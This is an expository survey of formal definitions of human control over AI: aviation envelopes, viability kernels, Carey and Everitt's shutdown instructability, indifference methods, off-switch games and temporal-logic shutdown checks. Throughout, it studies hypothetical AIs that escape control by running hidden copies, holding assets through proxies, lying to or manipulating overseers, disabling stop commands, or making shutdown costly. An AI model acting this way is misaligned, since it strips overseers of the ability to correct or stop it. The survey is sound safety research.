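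The criteria agree only loosely with what pilots experience. Macedo, Bidinotto and Bromfield, in *Loss of Control in Flight*, had six test pilots fly a simulated Boeing 777 with faults such as a failed engine or ice on the wings. After each manoeuvre, the pilots rated the handling on a standard ten-point scale, where 10 means loss of control. Over 108 manoeuvres, the correlation between the pilots' assessments and the results from the criteria was 0.47. Most of the manoeuvres were uneventful on both measures, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the criteria detect real losses of control. But in the most difficult task, a landing approach with ice, the pilots consistently reported that they had lost control, while the result under the criteria was typically "borderline".

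Macedo and colleagues offer two explanations: the limits describe an undamaged aircraft, and the tasks required pilots to keep pitch, bank and airspeed within set ranges, which kept the aircraft inside two of the envelopes almost automatically. None of the five envelopes measures how hard the pilot is working, so the chosen variables can look normal while the pilot struggles to keep them that way. Similarly, a society close to losing control of its AI systems might look normal.

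Kwatny and colleagues objected that the envelopes can classify an accident afterwards but don't explain how control was lost or predict when it will be. They therefore used controllability, which they studied in a NASA model of an airliner at 5.5% scale. As the simulated aircraft climbed more and more slowly towards a stall, they calculated how far its controllability matrix was from failing Kalman's rank test. The margin was 0.0019 at 83.8 feet per second, 0.0010 at 83.4, 0.0002 at 83.3 and 0 at the stall itself. The test alone would have classed the aircraft as controllable at every speed except the last. The margin is more useful for detecting a gradual loss of control because it shrinks before control disappears.

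They also computed a viability kernel, which they call the safe set. They set limits on speed and flight path angle, and found that a slow, descending aircraft could be within both limits but outside the safe set. Even with full thrust and maximum elevator, the wings could not produce enough lift to keep the aircraft within those limits. They say that leaving the safe set is, strictly speaking, a loss of control, but it need not be permanent. In another simulation, the aircraft stalled and spun for ten seconds, then recovered about 1,400 feet lower when the controls returned to their earlier settings. Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear Analysis of Aircraft Loss of Control*, extended the analysis to damaged aircraft, which can have difficulty moving from one steady motion to another even when both are possible.

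*Safe maneuvering envelope estimation based on a physical approach* works backwards from normal flight to find every state from which the aircraft can return to it, and treats these states as the envelope in which the aircraft can survive. The same calculation could show whether people can take back a task they have delegated to an AI. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a definition of an aircraft upset that uses limits of 45 degrees of bank, 25 degrees nose up and 10 degrees nose down. It adds that most commercial pilots spend over 99% of their careers within these limits, so they get little practice at returning to normal flight.

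Pfifer and Seiler's *Quantifying Loss of Control Envelopes via Robust Tracking Analysis* measures control more directly, by how closely the aircraft follows its commands. Its envelope contains the flight conditions in which the largest possible weighted tracking error is at most 1.3 times the design standard. This is probably the aviation measure closest to what people want from an AI system, since an aircraft that flew safely but ignored its commands would fail by this measure.

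Such an aircraft could pass the other tests, because aviation does not always require the pilot to be the one in control. Kwatny and colleagues note that most aircraft have automatic envelope protection, which may alter the pilot's commands or take over completely until the aircraft is back within its limits. An AI could protect a society's chosen variables in the same way, by overriding people whenever they were about to exceed a limit. Every variable would stay in its safe range, but people would have lost control. A definition of human control must therefore require that the inputs in the kernel belong to people, and it should count automation only if people can overrule it.

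### Envelopes for a society

The obvious candidates for a society's key variables are computing power, energy, weapons, money and law. A limit on their levels, such as a cap on the share of wealth that AI systems manage, is only a state predicate. A requirement that people can *change* the levels is closer to controllability. The table gives an example for each variable.

| Variable | What people must be able to do | How an AI could get round it |
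| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | Halve the amount available to any AI system within a day | Run copies on computers that nobody has registered |
| Energy | Cut off a data centre without cutting off a hospital | Arrange for both to depend on the same supply |
| Weapons | Disarm any automated weapon | Pay people who have weapons of their own |
| Money | Freeze any account that an AI controls | Hold assets in the names of people and firms |
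| Law | Change any rule that governs AI and have it enforced | Advise officials to interpret the new rule like the old one |

Someone has to choose this list and its thresholds. Wilborn and Foster had 24 incidents to work from, and Pfifer and Seiler still consider the flight data too scarce to set limits for every configuration of an aircraft. No society has yet lost control to AI, so there are no incidents to fit the thresholds to. The choice is partly political. A finance ministry and an army would probably choose different variables, and an AI developer would have reason to prefer variables whose thresholds its systems already meet.

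It also matters whose input h is. If h stands for whatever the government can do, the kernel may be the whole safe set even if the public has no influence. Coalition ability, the discrete counterpart of the discriminating kernel, is defined for an explicitly named group.

The limits on people's input can also change. Suppose a never exceeds 0.5 in x′ = x + h + a, but the human's limit starts at 1 and falls by 5% a year as people lose skills and authority. After 13 years it is 0.51 and the kernel is still the whole interval. After 14 years it is 0.49 and the kernel is empty. x might have stayed at 0 throughout, so someone watching only x would have noticed nothing, although the shrinking gap between the two limits would have given years of warning. A model that included the decline would give an empty kernel from the start.

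Variables left out of the model are harder to handle, because an AI can use them to get around a limit. Suppose the AI may add at most 0.5 to x each day and can store what it does not use in a reserve that the model omits, such as money or spare computers. People hold x at 0 for six days while the AI saves 3. On the seventh day, after people have made their choice, the AI uses its savings and that day's allowance to push x to 3.5, outside the safe set. A verifier using the model without the reserve would have proved that this could not happen. Adding the reserve to the model would reveal the danger, even if nobody set a limit on the reserve itself. The model therefore has to contain many more variables than the ones people want to control, which makes kernels even harder to compute.

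The AI might also change x by influencing people's decisions. A kernel shows only that people have a strategy that keeps x safe, not that they will use it. If the AI can persuade them to choose h = 1 every day, an a of just 0.5 takes x from 0 to 4.5 in three days, even though the kernel is still the whole interval.

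## Interventions on the human's decision in a causal model

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proposes a definition that covers both what people could do to stay safe and what they actually do. It requires that an AI would shut down if people asked, that people do ask when they need to, and that shutting it down does no net harm. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) argues that control is a causal notion, since an overseer who controls a system presumably has some causal effect on it through instructions.

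### Causal influence models

A *structural causal model* gives each variable a function that computes its value from other variables and a random input of its own. In the reservoir example, the dam's condition depends only on chance, the report depends on the dam's condition, and the command depends on the report. Drawing an arrow from each variable to the ones that depend on it gives a graph, which must not contain loops.

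An *intervention*, written do(V=v), replaces the function for V with the constant v and leaves the other functions unchanged. As *Agent Incentives* (2021) explains, this overrides the causes that normally determine V. The remaining functions then determine V's effects.

A *structural causal influence model* adds decision and utility variables to a causal model. A decision variable comes with a list of what the agent can observe when deciding, but no function that sets its value. The agent's policy supplies that function, and the result is an ordinary causal model in which one can calculate probabilities and the effects of interventions. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The utility is the students' test performance, which the decision affects directly and indirectly.

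### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt's shutdown problem is a model of this kind with the causal chain

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

- D₁ is the AI's first decision, which may affect what the human knows and whether a stop command will work.
- H is the human's request, with H = 0 for a request to shut down.
- D₂ is the AI's second decision, such as whether to obey.
- S is 0 if the AI has shut down, along with any other agents it has created.
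- U is the human's utility, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

D₂ and S are separate because an AI may decide to stop but be unable to, for instance if it has already made copies of itself that keep running. The human may also be able to shut the AI down whatever it decides.

Let U₀ be the utility that would result if an intervention do(S=0) shut the AI down, and let i be everything the human can observe before making the request. All probabilities and expectations assume the AI's actual policy. The three conditions are then:

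- *Obedience*: P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. If the human asked for a shutdown, the AI would certainly shut down.
- *Vigilance*: if E[U | i] < E[U₀ | i], then H = 0. The human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the AI proceed is worse than shutting it down. The policy must ensure this with probability 1, though the human may also ask more often than necessary.
- *Caution*: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down does no net harm on average.

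Carey and Everitt call a policy that meets all three *shutdown instructable*. They intended this as a variant of *corrigibility*, a term from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible AI tolerates or assists correction, does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it and any systems it builds.

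Soares and colleagues' definition depends partly on what the AI is trying to do, so formalising it directly would probably require a definition of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers one, based on how an agent would change its behaviour if someone intervened on its environment. Carey and Everitt's conditions concern only behaviour and its consequences, which makes them easier to test without access to the AI's internals. However, they allow some manipulation. For example, an AI that cured cancer could meet them while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because letting it continue would still be better than shutting it down.

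The conditions also allow the AI to influence the request. Some definitions forbid this. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, for example, requires that an AI neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing it, because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The reservoir example supports this view, because a true report of "unsound" causes the human to command a stop, as intended.

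### Why obedience needs an intervention

Obedience requires P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, meaning that the AI shuts down when H is set to 0, even if the human would never have asked. In the Stop ignored situation, setting H to 0 leaves the AI running, so this probability is 0 and the AI fails. Without the intervention, the condition would be P(S=0 | H=0) = 1, which covers only the occasions when people ask. If the dam were never unsound, the human would never command a stop, and this probability would be undefined. What Carey and Everitt call obedience "on distribution" requires only that a request and a failure to shut down never occur together, so an AI with a broken stop command would pass as long as nobody used the command.

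An intervention also distinguishes obedience from coincidence. Suppose an AI ignores every stop command, but reports the dam's condition truthfully and halts on its own whenever the dam is unsound. The human requests a stop on exactly those days. A halt follows every request, so P(S=0 | H=0) = 1 and the AI appears perfectly obedient in the records. But P(S=0 | do(H=0)) is only 0.1, because the dam is unsound on one day in ten and the AI halts only on those days.

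Therefore, when the AI and the human respond to the same facts, records alone can't show that the AI is obeying the human. To show that, someone has to issue stop commands at times unrelated to those facts, as in a fire drill, or know how the AI works.

### Why the three conditions guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if E[U] ≥ 0. To prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, they divide the human's possible observations into two groups.

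The first group contains the observations for which proceeding is worse than shutdown. Vigilance means that the human asks for a shutdown in these cases, and obedience means that the AI then shuts down. The actual utility is therefore the same as the utility of shutdown, so E[U | i] = E[U₀ | i]. For all other observations, proceeding is at least as good as shutdown by definition, so E[U | i] ≥ E[U₀ | i]. Averaging over both groups gives

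E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Obedience and vigilance guarantee that the policy does at least as well as shutdown. Only the last step uses caution, which guarantees that shutdown is acceptable.

The certainty requirement is stricter than necessary to guarantee benefit. If vigilance lapses with probability δ, and running the AI is never more than M worse than shutdown, the same argument gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀] − δM. This weaker bound might be more useful to a verifier, since no real overseer is perfectly attentive.

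### The reservoir under the three conditions

Suppose a day with the AI running is worth 1 if the dam is sound and −10 if it is unsound. A day with the AI off is worth 0, except in Shutdown costly, where the city has no water and the day is worth −5. Let H = 0 stand for *stop* and H = 1 for either of the other commands. The report belongs to D₁.

| Situation | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution | Expected utility |
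| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive | Holds | Holds | Holds | 0.9 |
| Stop ignored | Fails | Holds | Holds | −0.1 |
| Overseer misled | Holds | Fails | Holds | −0.1 |
| Shutdown costly | Holds | Holds | Fails | 0.4 |
| Commands ignored | Fails | Holds | Holds | −0.1 |

In Responsive, the AI runs on the 90% of days when the dam is sound and is off on the rest, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. In Stop ignored and Commands ignored, the AI also runs on unsound days, even though the human is vigilant and asks for a stop on every one of them, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1.

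In Overseer misled, a report of "sound" carries no information because the AI always gives it. Given everything the human can see, letting the AI run is therefore worth −0.1 and stopping it is worth 0. A vigilant human would stop the AI every day, but the human in this case never does.

The "Shutdown costly" example shows that the conditions, though sufficient for a benefit, are not necessary. The human still asks for a stop on unsound days, because stopping yields −5 and continuing yields −10. The expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, so the policy is beneficial because stops are rare. It isn't cautious, because caution depends on the utility of shutting the AI down every day, which would be −5.

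Caution prevents an AI from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable, even if the condition seems too strict. Suppose a day without water had a utility of −12. Stopping the AI would then be worse than letting it run with an unsound dam, so a vigilant human would have no reason to ask for a stop. If they never asked, expected utility would be −0.1, even with a fully obedient AI and a fully vigilant human.

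The definition of caution also specifies how bad the outcome of a shutdown can be, which the test about costly shutdown left open. The expected outcome must not fall below the neutral level. But someone has to choose that level. If the city decided that a day without water was acceptable and moved the zero down by 5, Shutdown costly would pass.

All five verdicts match intuition, which none of the earlier measures achieved, but the verdict on deception depends on the chosen probability and payoffs. If the dam is unsound with probability p and the AI always reports "sound", letting it run has an expected value of (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p, which is positive when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the dam is unsound on 5% of days, the expected value is 0.45, so a human who never stops the lying AI counts as vigilant. The AI then meets all three conditions, although an honest one would achieve 0.95.

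Carey and Everitt claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by deceiving the human or withholding information. Taken literally, this claim seems wrong in this example, because vigilance depends only on what the human can observe, and the AI controls part of that. Vigilance could instead require the human to ask for a stop whenever the AI's full information shows that one is needed. The lying AI would then fail this requirement, however rare the danger.

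Shutdown instructability also depends on who the human is. If the overseer in Overseer misled became suspicious and commanded a stop every day, all three conditions would hold and expected utility would be 0. An AI that obeys a dictator could be shutdown instructable relative to the dictator even if nobody else can stop it.

The model has one request and one shutdown, but Carey and Everitt suggest treating a longer history as a series of shutdown problems. In each, D₂ is the current decision and D₁ covers all the earlier ones. If the AI breaks the stop command on Monday night, it passes Monday's problem but fails Tuesday's. To rule this out in advance, a verifier would have to check Tuesday's problem on Monday.

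### Shutdown alignment

Vigilance can require constant supervision, which may be impractical. An alternative is for the AI to shut itself down when it should, without waiting for a request. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if it satisfies, for every observation i that can occur:

if E[U | i] < E[U₀ | i], then P(S=0 | i) = 1.

An AI that certainly shuts down has E[U | i] = E[U₀ | i], so the condition means that the AI's actual behaviour is never worse than shutdown, given what the human can observe. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and every policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial.

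The converse fails, as Carey and Everitt show with a chatbot that earns reward by keeping people talking. The human either enjoys the conversation (L = 1) or dislikes it (L = 0), with equal probability. They ask the chatbot to shut down exactly when they dislike the conversation, unless it manipulates them, in which case they ask exactly when they enjoy it. The human's utility is 1 for a conversation they enjoy, −1 for one they dislike, and 0 if the chatbot shuts down.

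Carey and Everitt discuss the first and last of the policies below. The other two follow from the same equations.

| Chatbot's policy | Obedience | Vigilance | Shutdown aligned | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't manipulate, then obey | Holds | Holds | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, then obey | Holds | Fails | No | −1/2 |
| Don't manipulate, then do the opposite | Fails | Holds | No | −1/2 |
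| Manipulate, then do the opposite | Fails | Holds | Yes | 1/2 |

The last policy gets the right result by reversing the request twice. The chatbot manipulates a human who dislikes the conversation into asking for more of it, then shuts down. Vigilance holds only technically. The chatbot never runs when it shouldn't, so the human never fails to make a necessary request.

This chatbot is as good, judged by outcomes, as one that respects and obeys the human. But it shuts down if and only if the human asks it not to, so it is hard to say that the human controls it.

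Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown aligned AI has to let the human give an accurate instruction and then follow it, provided the AI is cautious, does not always shut down, and can reliably shut itself down. The proof also requires the AI to be unsure enough of the human's values that shutdown might be the better option whenever the human asks for it or is not vigilant. This theorem does not apply to the manipulative chatbot, because the chatbot can work out the human's tastes exactly from the reversed request. The theorem guarantees only *weak* shutdown instructability, where the AI need obey just the requests that people actually make.

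### Non-obstruction, or what happens if people change their minds

In 2020, Alexander Turner suggested that people want corrigible AI because it would not get in their way if they wanted something else. He called this *non-obstruction*. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it. Carey and Everitt formalized both ideas.

A change of mind can be modelled as a pair of interventions. The first replaces the function for U, the human's utility, to give the human new values. The second replaces the function for H, the human's decision, to give them new behaviour to go with those values. A policy is non-obstructive for a list of such pairs if, under each of them, the human's expected utility is at least as high as it would be if the AI were shut down (E[U] ≥ E[U₀]).

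Only an AI that always shuts down passes for every conceivable pair, since people might come to hate having an AI run and still not ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt therefore consider *vigilance-preserving* changes, which leave the human vigilant in every case where they were vigilant before. According to their Theorem 14, a policy passes for every such change exactly when it meets both the obedience and vigilance conditions.

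One direction of the proof reuses the earlier argument. New values cannot affect obedience because U comes after S in the causal chain, and new behaviour cannot affect it because do(H=0) overrides whatever would normally determine the request. Vigilance still holds by assumption. Obedience and vigilance then imply E[U] ≥ E[U₀], as before.

For the other direction, if a policy is not obedient, there is some observation after which the AI might ignore a shutdown request. We can change the human's behavior so that they request shutdown after that observation, and change their values so that being ignored is bad enough to make the AI do worse than shutdown. Similarly, if a policy does not ensure vigilance, we can make it extremely bad for the AI to run when the human should have requested shutdown.

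The chatbot that manipulates the human and then does the opposite of what they ask fails this test. Suppose the human comes to want only to be obeyed, with utility 1 if the chatbot does as they ask and −1 if it doesn't. The human's expected utility is then −1 with the chatbot running, compared with 0 if it is shut down.

The self-halting reservoir AI fails for the same reason. It is shutdown aligned and has an expected utility of 0.9, the same as the Responsive AI. Suppose the city wants to send divers down to inspect the gates, so running the AI on a sound day now has a utility of −20 and the human commands a stop every morning. The self-halting AI still runs on 90% of days, so its expected utility is −18. The Responsive AI stops every morning and gets 0.

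Theorem 14 therefore supports the intuition that an AI which happens to do what people want may still be out of their control. It also shows why the intervention in the definition of obedience is worthwhile, since people may never have the change of mind that would expose a broken override. The theorem does not cover AIs that make shutdown terrible. Non-obstruction compares the AI only with shutdown, so such an AI passes the test more easily, and Shutdown costly is non-obstructive.

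### The need to know what people want

Carey and Everitt concede the main difficulty with their definition, which is that vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility. Anyone who could write down U could build an AI to maximise it, and would then have much less need for instructions, though they add that instructability could still help with non-obstruction. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible AI partly to protect against mistakes in the utility function, so a method that needs the correct utility function is not a satisfactory solution.

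The objection is stronger against using the definition to build an AI than against using it to check one, because a check often requires only part of U. For example, Responsive passes as long as running is good when the dam is sound and bad when it is unsound, and stopping is neutral, whether the danger is worth −10 or −50.

The result for Overseer misled is less robust. If running with an unsound dam were worth −8, letting the lying AI run would be worth 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and vigilance would hold. A verifier could deal with this by requiring vigilance for a range of utilities, much as guaranteed safe AI checks a set of probability distributions when the odds are unknown. If the utility of running with an unsound dam ranged from −5 to −20, Overseer misled would fail and Responsive would still pass. This works as long as people agree on which outcomes are better than shutdown. If the range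 included the utilities of people who wanted the gates locked on sound days as well, only an overseer who stopped the AI every day would be vigilant for all of them.

Carey and Everitt suggest ways to approximate the two conditions without full knowledge of U. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the overseer, an AI could learn to describe the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools could help to detect lies. Penalties such as attainable utility preservation could encourage caution by favouring small or reversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short, especially since vigilance has to hold with probability 1.

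The definition of obedience does not refer to U, but it requires a definition of shutdown. The reservoir model includes one as an assumption. Abruptly switching off an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has delegated its work to other agents could achieve nothing. Carey and Everitt say that ideally an AI would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user, which is harder to define than switching it off.

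### Indifference methods

Carey and Everitt use their framework to compare three earlier objectives meant to make an AI accept shutdown. None of the three ensures shutdown instructability without strong assumptions.

*Utility indifference* pays the AI for being shut down. The AI has a normal reward Rᴺ and a shutdown reward Rˢ. If the human asks for a shutdown, it also receives the compensation

f = E[Rᴺ | H=1] − E[Rˢ | H=0],

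which makes its expected reward the same whether or not the request comes. Suppose the reservoir AI earns 1 for each day it runs and 0 for each day it is off. Without compensation, it earns 0.9 a day by telling the truth and 1 by always reporting "sound". With a compensation of 1 for each stop, it earns 1 either way.

That removes the AI's reason to lie but gives it no reason to tell the truth. If inspecting the dam lowered the AI's utility by 0.01, it would skip the inspection and might as well report "sound" every morning. The AI also makes its first decision as if no stop command will ever come, so it would not give up 0.01 utility to repair a broken stop command, and it might create other agents that can't be shut down.

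Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference gives weak shutdown instructability under four assumptions. Every first decision that is best when no stop instruction comes must (1) ensure vigilance and (2) leave obedience possible. In addition, (3) every instruction must have some chance of being given, and (4) shutdown must never be harmful on average. Assumption (1) already includes much of what one would like to prove.

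*Causal indifference* replaces the compensation with interventions. The AI maximises

E[Rᴺ | do(H=1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H=0)],

so it prepares for both requests and gains nothing by changing which one the human makes. This AI would repair the stop command, because the second term penalises it for running after a request to shut down. The method gives full shutdown instructability if an obedient policy exists and if, for a large enough penalty, the optimal policies ensure vigilance and are cautious. But it still gives the AI no reason to inform the human. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulating the overseer increases the AI's reward even when H is held fixed. Under both indifference methods, the AI manipulates the overseer and then obeys, and the human's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutdown.

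Jessica Taylor described a different problem in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). Under do(H=1), the AI has to imagine that people want to stop it but their request fails to appear. They would presumably try something else, such as bombing the AI, so it has a reason to prevent that, perhaps by manipulating them. Taylor traced the problem to the AI ignoring most of the likely situations, which gives it strange beliefs about how people's intentions relate to the button.

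Newer proposals continue this line of work. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts from any goal and scores each action by how well it would serve that goal if the AI rejected all updates, so the AI gains nothing by preventing an update. The paper reports that in tests on simple navigation puzzles and on language models writing code, the systems accepted shutdown and goal changes and still performed well when no updates came. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives separate safety objectives strict priority over the task.

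### Assistance games

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* gives the AI the human's utility as its objective without telling it what that utility is, so the AI has to infer it from the human's behaviour. Researchers call such set-ups assistance games. The best-known result concerns the off-switch game. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains, an AI that is unsure of its objective has a positive incentive to preserve its off switch, because it treats the human's decision to switch it off as evidence that continuing would have been bad by its own standards.

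The reservoir numbers illustrate this if the human can inspect the dam and the AI cannot. Ignoring the human and always running is worth −0.1 a day, staying off is worth 0, and obeying a human who never makes mistakes is worth 0.9, so the AI obeys.

Now suppose that the human gives the wrong command on 10% of days, and that the AI believes the dam is unsound on only 1% of days. The AI calculates that obeying is worth 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.881 and that always running is worth 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, so it ignores the human. If its belief is correct, the city gains slightly. But if the dam is really unsound on 10% of days, the AI ignores the human because of a mistake the human could have corrected, and the result is worth −0.1 instead of the 0.71 that obeying would have been worth.

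Earlier work identified both weaknesses. Milli and colleagues showed in 2017 that an AI can do better by not always obeying literally when people are not perfectly rational, and Carey found in 2018 that an inaccurate prior can make the AI ignore instructions. *The Veto Variable* adds that an AI with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its switch and learn what it needs before deciding. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues showed that private information can lead even an AI with the right objective to resist shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the off-switch result assumes an AI that already tries to maximise human utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

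Carey and Everitt prove that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning produces a shutdown aligned policy if the AI knows the human's values by the time of its second decision, can control whether it shuts down, and knows everything the human has observed. The human must also never request an unnecessary shutdown. Even under these demanding assumptions, the policy may be obstructive.

In the counterexample, the human has one of three preferences. Manipulation yields slightly more utility than honesty and distorts the human's report in a way the AI thinks it can decode, so the AI manipulates the human and decodes the report. If manipulation affects this human differently than the AI assumed, expected utility is −2/3, which is worse than shutdown. An AI that left the human alone and did as they asked would achieve 2/3 in either case.

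Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises any chosen reward subject to the constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. If any policy satisfies all three, the algorithm returns one that does, and that policy is shutdown instructable by definition. In guaranteed safe AI terms, the constraints are the specification, and the reward can be whatever the task requires. The hard part is supplying the probabilities used in the constraints, including those for how the human will respond to everything the AI might show them.

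## Shutdown and override as properties of branching futures

Even without probabilities for how people will respond to an AI, a verifier can answer the narrower question of whether a stop command works in every course of events the model allows. Computer scientists have had a language for stating such requirements since the early 1980s.

### Computation tree logic

A model usually allows several next states, so the possible futures form a tree that branches at every step. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes this tree with pairs of letters. The first letter is A if a condition must hold on all paths through the tree, or E if one path is enough. The second letter gives the time:

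- X means in the next state.
- F means now or in some later state.
- G means now and in every later state.

AF off means that the AI will eventually be off whatever happens, and EF off means only that it could eventually be off. The pairs can be nested, so AG EF off means that "off" can still be reached from every point on every path. Randour, in *Computation tree logic*, points out that a logic of single histories cannot express this, because each point in a single history has only one future.

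Checking a CTL formula takes fairly little computation. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) describes a procedure that labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the simplest parts. Its running time is proportional to the length of the formula and to the size of the model. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's program could check several hundred states in seconds. The reservoir model has only 39 states that can occur, even if the human may give any command on any day.

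### Three ways to require shutdown

Let "stop" be true on days when the human commands a stop. Let "off" be true on days when the AI does not run, and in the permanent state the AI enters by switching itself off.

The simplest candidate is AG EF off, which requires that shutdown always remain possible. It holds in all five situations, because the AI can switch itself off on any night. But E requires only that a path exist, not that any particular person can choose it. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, reproduces a textbook example with two vending machines. After the customer pays, one machine picks soda or beer by itself, and the other has a button for each drink but blocks one of them. Both drinks are possible on either machine, but the customer doesn't control which one comes out.

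If we assume that the AI never switches itself off or changes the situation, the formula fails in Stop ignored and Commands ignored, as it should. But it still does not distinguish human choice from chance. The self-halting AI from the previous section, which ignores every command and stops whenever the dam is unsound, would still satisfy the formula because an unsound day is always possible.

The second candidate is AG(stop → AF off), which requires every stop command to eventually lead to a halt. Clarke and colleagues used a formula of the same form to check that a program waiting for a shared resource always eventually gets it.

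| Situation | AG EF off | AG(stop → AF off), if the AI leaves the situation alone | AG(stop → AF off), whatever the AI does overnight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Stop ignored | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Overseer misled | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Shutdown costly | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Commands ignored | Holds | Fails | Fails |

This formula detects a broken stop command but not a lie or a city without water. Responsive fails in the last column, as it did for the discriminating kernel, because the AI can disable the command overnight. The formula holds there only if the AI's policy never moves to the states Stop ignored or Commands ignored, so a verifier has to examine the policy as well as the model.

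The verifier must also allow any command after any history. Otherwise the formula would hold even if the stop command were broken, provided nobody ever used it. The intervention in Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience serves the same purpose.

AF sets no time limit, so an AI that halted a century after the stop command would satisfy the formula. This matters for the self-halting AI, which fails the formula only because the dam might stay sound forever. That path has probability 0, so a modeller would probably exclude it, which Clarke and colleagues make possible by counting only "fair" paths, on which chosen conditions keep recurring. If unsound days keep recurring, the AI halts at some point after every stop command and satisfies the formula without having obeyed any of them.

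The third candidate therefore adds a deadline. AG(stop → off) requires the AI to halt on the same day, and AG(stop → (off ∨ AX off)) allows it one more day. The self-halting AI fails for every fixed deadline, but it might pass a probabilistic requirement, such as halting within k days with probability at least 0.99. After a stop command on a sound day, it has a 52% chance of halting within the next seven days and a 99% chance within 44, so this requirement excludes it only if k is less than 44.

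It also matters whether the 99% requirement applies on average or in each state. If it applies on average over all stop commands, an AI could meet it while ignoring every command given during a flood, as long as those were less than 1% of commands. Requiring 99% in each state where someone commands a stop rules this out, provided that the model records floods. A vigilant human in the reservoir example would command about 37 stops a year. Even if the AI obeyed each with 99% probability, and failures were independent, the chance that it obeyed all of them would be about 69%.

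### What "off" has to cover

These formulas are accurate only if the label "off" is, and the modeller has to attach that label to states by hand. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, notes that a physical switch is often enough for a limited system such as a self-driving car, but not for an advanced AI with an internet connection, which can create new devices and programs to act through. In his model, an action is therefore any set of commands that the AI could send to any device or sub-agent that might ever exist, and commands to things that don't exist yet have no effect. A model that listed only today's machines could label the AI "off" while a copy it had since started was still running.

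Copies and sub-agents are probably the easier part, at least in theory. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) suggest that a modeller could count a shutdown as safe only if the AI has created no remote sub-agents, though they concede that this may be hard to quantify in practice.

"Off" is harder to define when an AI delegates its work. If the reservoir AI hires another company's software to move the gates, switching off the AI leaves the gates moving. The modeller can instead define "off" by its effects, as in the reservoir model, where a stop locks the gates. But an AI's effects rarely end when it does. Water it released yesterday is still flowing downstream today, and if "off" required all such effects to have ended, hardly any AI that had ever acted could be off. The modeller has to choose which effects, if any, must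 end before the AI counts as off, and CTL has no rule for making that choice.

Some systems are also dangerous to halt, so Gunter and colleagues let the modeller count only harmless shutdowns. In the reservoir example, changing "off" to "off, with the city supplied" makes Shutdown costly fail the second formula. The deadline then has to suit the process, since an hour is a long time to stop a chatbot but might be too short for a chemical plant. An exception such as "unless halting would be dangerous" would be riskier than a longer deadline, because someone would have to judge the danger, and the AI may be the only one with the information to do so.

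Finally, the AI has to stay off. CTL can express this with U, for "until":

AG(off → ¬E[¬restart U (¬off ∧ ¬restart)])

In words, once the AI is off, there is no path on which it resumes before people restart it.

### Off-switch games

A formula can check whether an AI's policy preserves a stop command, but it doesn't explain why an AI would choose such a policy. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied that incentive with a game in which a robot considers an action worth U to a human. The robot has only a probability distribution for U, while the human knows its value. The robot can bypass the switch and act, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also wait and let the human decide. A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0, so the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

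Δ = min(P(U>0) · E[U | U>0], P(U<0) · E[−U | U<0]).

Δ, the AI's gain from waiting, is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. With the reservoir's payoffs of 1 and −10, and a human who can inspect the dam, Δ is min(0.9, 1) = 0.9. If the AI believes the dam is unsound on only 1% of days, Δ falls to min(0.99, 0.1) = 0.1. Δ is 0 if the AI has no doubt about whether the action is good.

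If the human pressed the switch at random, the decision would carry no information, and waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices. Even occasional mistakes can make the AI bypass the human, as the reservoir example in the previous section showed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this kind of conclusion in some cases. In their example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch.

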